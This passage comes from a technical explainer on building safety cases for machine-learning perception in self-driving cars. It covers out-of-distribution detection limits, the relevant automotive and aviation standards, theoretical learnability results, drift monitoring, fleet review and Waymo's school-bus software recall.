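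The miss rate for new kinds is even harder to estimate, because nobody can test a detector on inputs they haven't thought of. The team should therefore assume that the detector misses every new kind, and show that the total is acceptable anyway. In this example, that means relying on something else, such as the lidar check for solid objects. Passing a test on all ten held-back kinds would not justify assuming a lower miss rate. It would give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of other kinds the detector fails on, which would reduce the bottom row to about 0.2 if the fallback always worked, but the bound requires a random sample of kinds, and nobody can draw one.

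### What the standards and guidance require

For years, the car industry's main safety standard was ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Henriksson reports that its software part lists 75 techniques for reducing risk. For the most serious hazards, about two thirds of them either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. One of these is fault injection, in which engineers corrupt a value in a program to see whether the program still works. Corrupting one weight out of several million in a neural network shows very little.

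Two newer automotive documents address this gap. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on hazards that arise without any fault, classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. Finding unknown hazardous scenarios is the same problem as filling in the bottom row of the table. The standard also covers monitoring after release, so that manufacturers can look for hazards that testing didn't reveal.

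ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including its data and its monitoring in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document with an initial life of three years, so ISO has to decide around the end of 2027 whether to extend ISO/PAS 8800, convert it into another type of document or withdraw it. Before it was published, Henriksson complained that neither document explained how to evaluate safety measures for neural networks. A team that cites them should still justify its own choice of detector tests.

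The University of York published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, in 2021 as voluntary guidance rather than a standard. It has six stages, from defining the component's role through requirements, data, learning and verification to deployment. At each stage, the team fills in a pattern for part of the safety argument. For deployment, the team has to consider how the system will check its assumptions during use and tolerate the component's errors. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system from the previous section, used AMLAS for their safety case.

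UL 4600 also centres on a safety case, but for a whole autonomous vehicle that nobody supervises in normal operation. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition in April 2020, and its topics include data integrity and the validation of autonomy. The third edition, of March 2023, added autonomous trucks to its scope (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's web shop still listed that edition as the most recent (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023).

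UL 4600 describes the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the claim about OOD inputs, the pedestrian team could count large objects that reviewers find in unflagged recordings. If the count exceeds the safety case's limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Aviation guidance is stricter about data, but the rules are still changing. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, 2026) read EASA's guidance as requiring proof that ODD coverage has no critical gaps. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), the certification guidance requires supervising the operating conditions and checking that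 they match the training distribution.

Coverage can be complete only at a chosen level of detail. If a team divides each of the six landing quantities from the runway ODD into ten ranges, it gets a million combinations. The 14,433 training images of the first runway dataset could cover at most 1.4% of them. Even a dataset that covered every combination could have no images of some unlisted object on the runway.

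EASA is also turning its guidance into formal rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal with requirements for particular areas of aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA also opened a new version of the concept paper for comment in June. An aviation team should therefore record which version its safety case follows.

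### Whether anyone can guarantee detection

A mathematical guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar inputs would make the safety case much easier to make. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when such a guarantee is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setting, a training algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled examples, all in-distribution. In use, a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from an unknown OOD distribution, and the resulting classifier must reject those and classify the rest.

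Let $D$ be the mixture that the system meets in use, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers the algorithm can produce, and $R_D(h)$ the expected loss of classifier $h$ on that mixture. Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable if, for every mixture $D$ in a stated family,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R_D(A(S))] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h) \leq \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

where $S$ is the training sample. The algorithm must approach the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ as the training data grow, and the same rate $\varepsilon(n)$ must apply to the whole family.

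Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make this impossible. Suppose 10% of ordinary images and 50% of fog images are equally grey and featureless, and the detector handles all other images correctly. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are fog images, accepting the grey images gives errors on $0.5\pi$ of all inputs, and rejecting them gives errors on $0.1(1-\pi)$. Accepting them is better only when fog makes up less than a sixth of the inputs. The training data contain no fog and give no information about $\pi$, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing.

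Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. For families that allow any share of OOD inputs, detection is learnable only if, for every weight $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

$$\inf_{h}\,[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)] = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the losses on the two parts. In words, a single classifier must be able to come as close as anyone likes to the best result on both parts at once. For the grey images with $\alpha = 1/6$, the left side is about 0.083 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails.

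Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be unlearnable even when the two parts of the mixture never overlap. In the family of all such mixtures, detection is not learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension for the decision to accept or reject and contains classifiers that accept infinitely many inputs. For standard fully connected networks of a suitable size, they prove that detection is learnable in this family exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

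The number of possible camera images is finite, but too large for that to help much. A high-definition colour frame has about 6.2 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. A detector can satisfy the definition by rejecting every image that isn't identical to a training image. It has no missed detections if in-distribution and out-of-distribution images don't overlap, and its false alarms disappear once the training set contains nearly everything the camera can ordinarily produce, but no car will ever have such a training set.

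OOD detection is learnable for some narrower families of distributions. If a family has a finite number of in-distribution distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single classifier can be nearly optimal both on that distribution and on every OOD distribution the family pairs with it. To rely on this result, a team has to specify in advance what the OOD inputs could be, which it usually can't do.

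These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so they don't show that a particular detector will miss a particular deer. They do give an assessor good reason to reject a claim that a detector "catches out-of-distribution inputs" if it doesn't specify which ones. The conformal guarantee used to set the alarm threshold avoids the problem only because it limits false alarms, which depend on familiar images alone.

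### Proofs that depend on stated assumptions

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim (2024) argues that engineers can still prove something useful about a car's safety. He starts from a small operating-system kernel, for which engineers can already prove the absence of faults such as deadlocks. He adds sensors with known failure rates and simple, verified code that blocks any command from the neural network that would break a set of driving rules. The proof shows that the car will drive safely if the model of the world used in the proof is right, but it doesn't show that the model is right.

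Manheim takes his rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines how a car must drive so that it doesn't cause accidents. When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, the required gap is about 23 metres. If the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 32 metres, and the proof for 23 metres no longer applies.

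Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this is the standard approach in safety engineering and works well for known hazards. The difficulty is perception, because the controller can be cautious only if the perception system estimates its own uncertainty accurately. He considers this solved for in-distribution inputs. For unfamiliar ones, the system needs internal features that distinguish them from familiar inputs, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it has them. The experiment in which a network's features for dogs and cats almost completely overlapped supports him. He adds that prediction has the same problem, since companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move unpredictably. He concludes that safety in an open world can't be proved.

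Manheim agreed with this in general but said it didn't rule out his narrower aim, a car that doesn't cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed his title accordingly.

A third participant was much more critical, calling the RSS definitions far too simple. He pointed out that the system can misread the layout of the road even when the sensors are accurate, and that the proof assumes pedestrians follow the rules too. Manheim had stated the assumption about pedestrians in his amended text, but the point about misreading the road is serious. In fog, the camera can work perfectly while the component misses a child, and "the sensors work correctly" sounds as if it covers only the hardware.

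Dietterich's compromise suits a safety case well. The pedestrian team can prove that the car stops in time if the component reports a person at 23 metres and the brakes achieve 6 m/s². It can list the component's report as a separate assumption and support it with test results. The proof is still useful because it rules out errors in the planner's arithmetic.

### Testing for slow drift

Some assumptions that hold at approval later stop holding. A two-sample test compares recent data with reference data and measures how unlikely a difference that large would be if both came from the same distribution. It can detect a change too small to show in any single image.

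The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the median OOD score of each drive. Let $F(s)$ be the share of reference drives with a value of at most $s$, and $G(s)$ the same share for recent drives. The test measures the largest gap between them,

$$D = \sup_s |F(s) - G(s)|$$

With $n$ reference drives and $m$ recent ones, a gap above about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$ would occur by chance only 5% of the time. For 1,000 reference drives and 200 recent ones, the limit is 0.105. If dirt on the lenses raises the scores so that the typical recent drive ranks at the 60th percentile of the reference drives instead of the 50th, the gap is around 0.1, and the test may well miss it until more drives come in.

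A test on one score can't detect changes that leave the score alone. If electric scooters replace half the bicycles and the detector gives both the same score, $D$ stays near zero. The maximum mean discrepancy compares whole feature vectors instead:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are reference inputs, $y$ and $y'$ are recent inputs, and $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. The result is zero if the distributions are the same, and larger if inputs are more similar within each group than between the groups. To find out what value is surprising, the team shuffles the drives between the two groups several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large. It should shuffle whole drives, not single frames.

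With very large samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will flag differences too small to matter. With a million independent values on each side, for example, its limit falls to 0.002. The team should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap it cares about. It should also compare November with the previous November, because a comparison with July will mostly detect seasonal changes such as bare trees and low sun.

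Averages over the fleet can hide a fault in one vehicle. If one car out of 500 has a loose camera mounting, the fleet's average score hardly changes, so the team should also compare each car with the others. Testing 500 cars every week at a 1% significance level produces about five false alarms a week, while a 0.01% level produces about one every 20 weeks.

Drift doesn't prove that the component has become worse, so the next step after a drift alarm is to label a random sample of recent images and measure the error.

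### Labelling alarms and quiet drives

The car should save a few seconds of video around each alarm, along with the scores, the component's outputs and the software version. People then decide whether the input was unfamiliar, whether the outputs were correct, and whether the fallback helped. Hodge and colleagues recommend a written update strategy that states the immediate response to an alert and how the team will assess its impact and correct the problem.

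The team can work out what share of alarms are true by labelling them, but to estimate how many unfamiliar objects the detector missed, it also has to review unflagged video. Suppose reviewers confirm 500 true alarms in a million minutes of driving. They also watch 2,000 randomly chosen one-minute clips that raised no alarm, and find unfamiliar objects in two. Scaled up to the million minutes, that is about 1,000 missed encounters, so the detector caught about a third of the total.

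Two clips are too few for a precise estimate. The exact interval for the number of missed encounters runs from about 120 to 3,600, so the detector caught somewhere between 12% and 81% of encounters. Watching more clips narrows the interval slowly. The team can narrow it more efficiently by sampling heavily where misses are likely, such as clips with scores just below the threshold or with a lidar return that matches nothing in the camera's output, and then weighting the results to correct for how often it sampled each group. It must still sample some clips that look uneventful, because an object that shows up in none of these signals can be found only there.

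Reviewing costs money every month, and after a year with few problems a manager may see little reason to continue. Dietterich recommends the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organisation must actively maintain. In his view, the biggest threats to that work are often budget cuts and turnover among the staff responsible for it. A safety case can include continued reviewing as an assumption, for example that trained reviewers label at least 2,000 random clips a month. If they label fewer, the claim about missed detections loses its support.

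### After a change to the software

Each time the team retrains the component, it has to refit the detector and recalibrate the threshold before testing either. The team should give the component, the detector, the threshold and the calibration data a single version number. Otherwise a car could receive a new component with an old threshold, and the detector's false-alarm rate would be unknown.

Comparing totals can hide new weaknesses. Suppose the old detector caught 800 of 1,000 stored OOD encounters and the new one catches 820. The new one might catch 80 that the old one missed and miss 60 that the old one caught. A difference of 80 against 60 could easily be due to chance, but the 60 newly missed encounters are still worth reviewing. If most of them show mud on the lens, the update has weakened a protection that the safety case relies on.

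Once developers have used the stored encounters to improve the detector, those encounters become tuning data. The team can still use them to check that old mistakes have not returned, and collect new ones from the fleet to evaluate the detector.

It also helps to run the new version silently in some cars for a few weeks, with the old version still in control. This shows how often the new detector would raise an alarm in ordinary traffic. It doesn't fully test the fallback, because the car never acts on the new alarms.

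### Waymo's fix for school buses

A software change led to one of Waymo's recalls, and the US safety regulator is still examining whether the remedy worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it on.

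Nothing in the filing suggests that the buses looked unfamiliar, so an OOD detector probably would not have raised an alarm. The example is still relevant to the pedestrian team because a change to one part exposed a fault in how the software used another. Retesting only the changed part might not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's field monitoring detected an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own evaluation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo validated a correction and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related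 to the behaviour.

Further incidents followed. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating one in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar ones, and has not yet determined the probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the remedy complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

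Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The affected software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, compared with a year afterwards. If there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before and 30 in the year after, most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than three quarters. On the other hand, the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations are also an incomplete count, since the first known event didn't lead to one.

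A better measure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. If the original rate were one in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 6,000 independent encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that a fix had at least halved the rate. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could in principle count these encounters, but neither its recall filing nor its reply includes a count.

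The later incidents may also have other causes. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that a remote operator misidentified a school bus in at least one case. If so, violations could continue even if a correction to the car's own decisions worked as intended. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA wants to identify the causes of the later reports, so its query covers this possibility.

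Wilson also reports that Waymo considers the recall process a poor fit for software that improves continuously. Fast updates let a company correct a fault in days, but it can gather evidence that the correction works only as fast as its cars meet school buses. A temporary restriction can protect people in the meantime. Local officials asked Waymo to limit its service near schools while children were boarding and leaving buses, but according to Wilson the company declined. The pedestrian car's team could write such a restriction into the safety case in advance, along with the number of trouble-free encounters needed to lift it.
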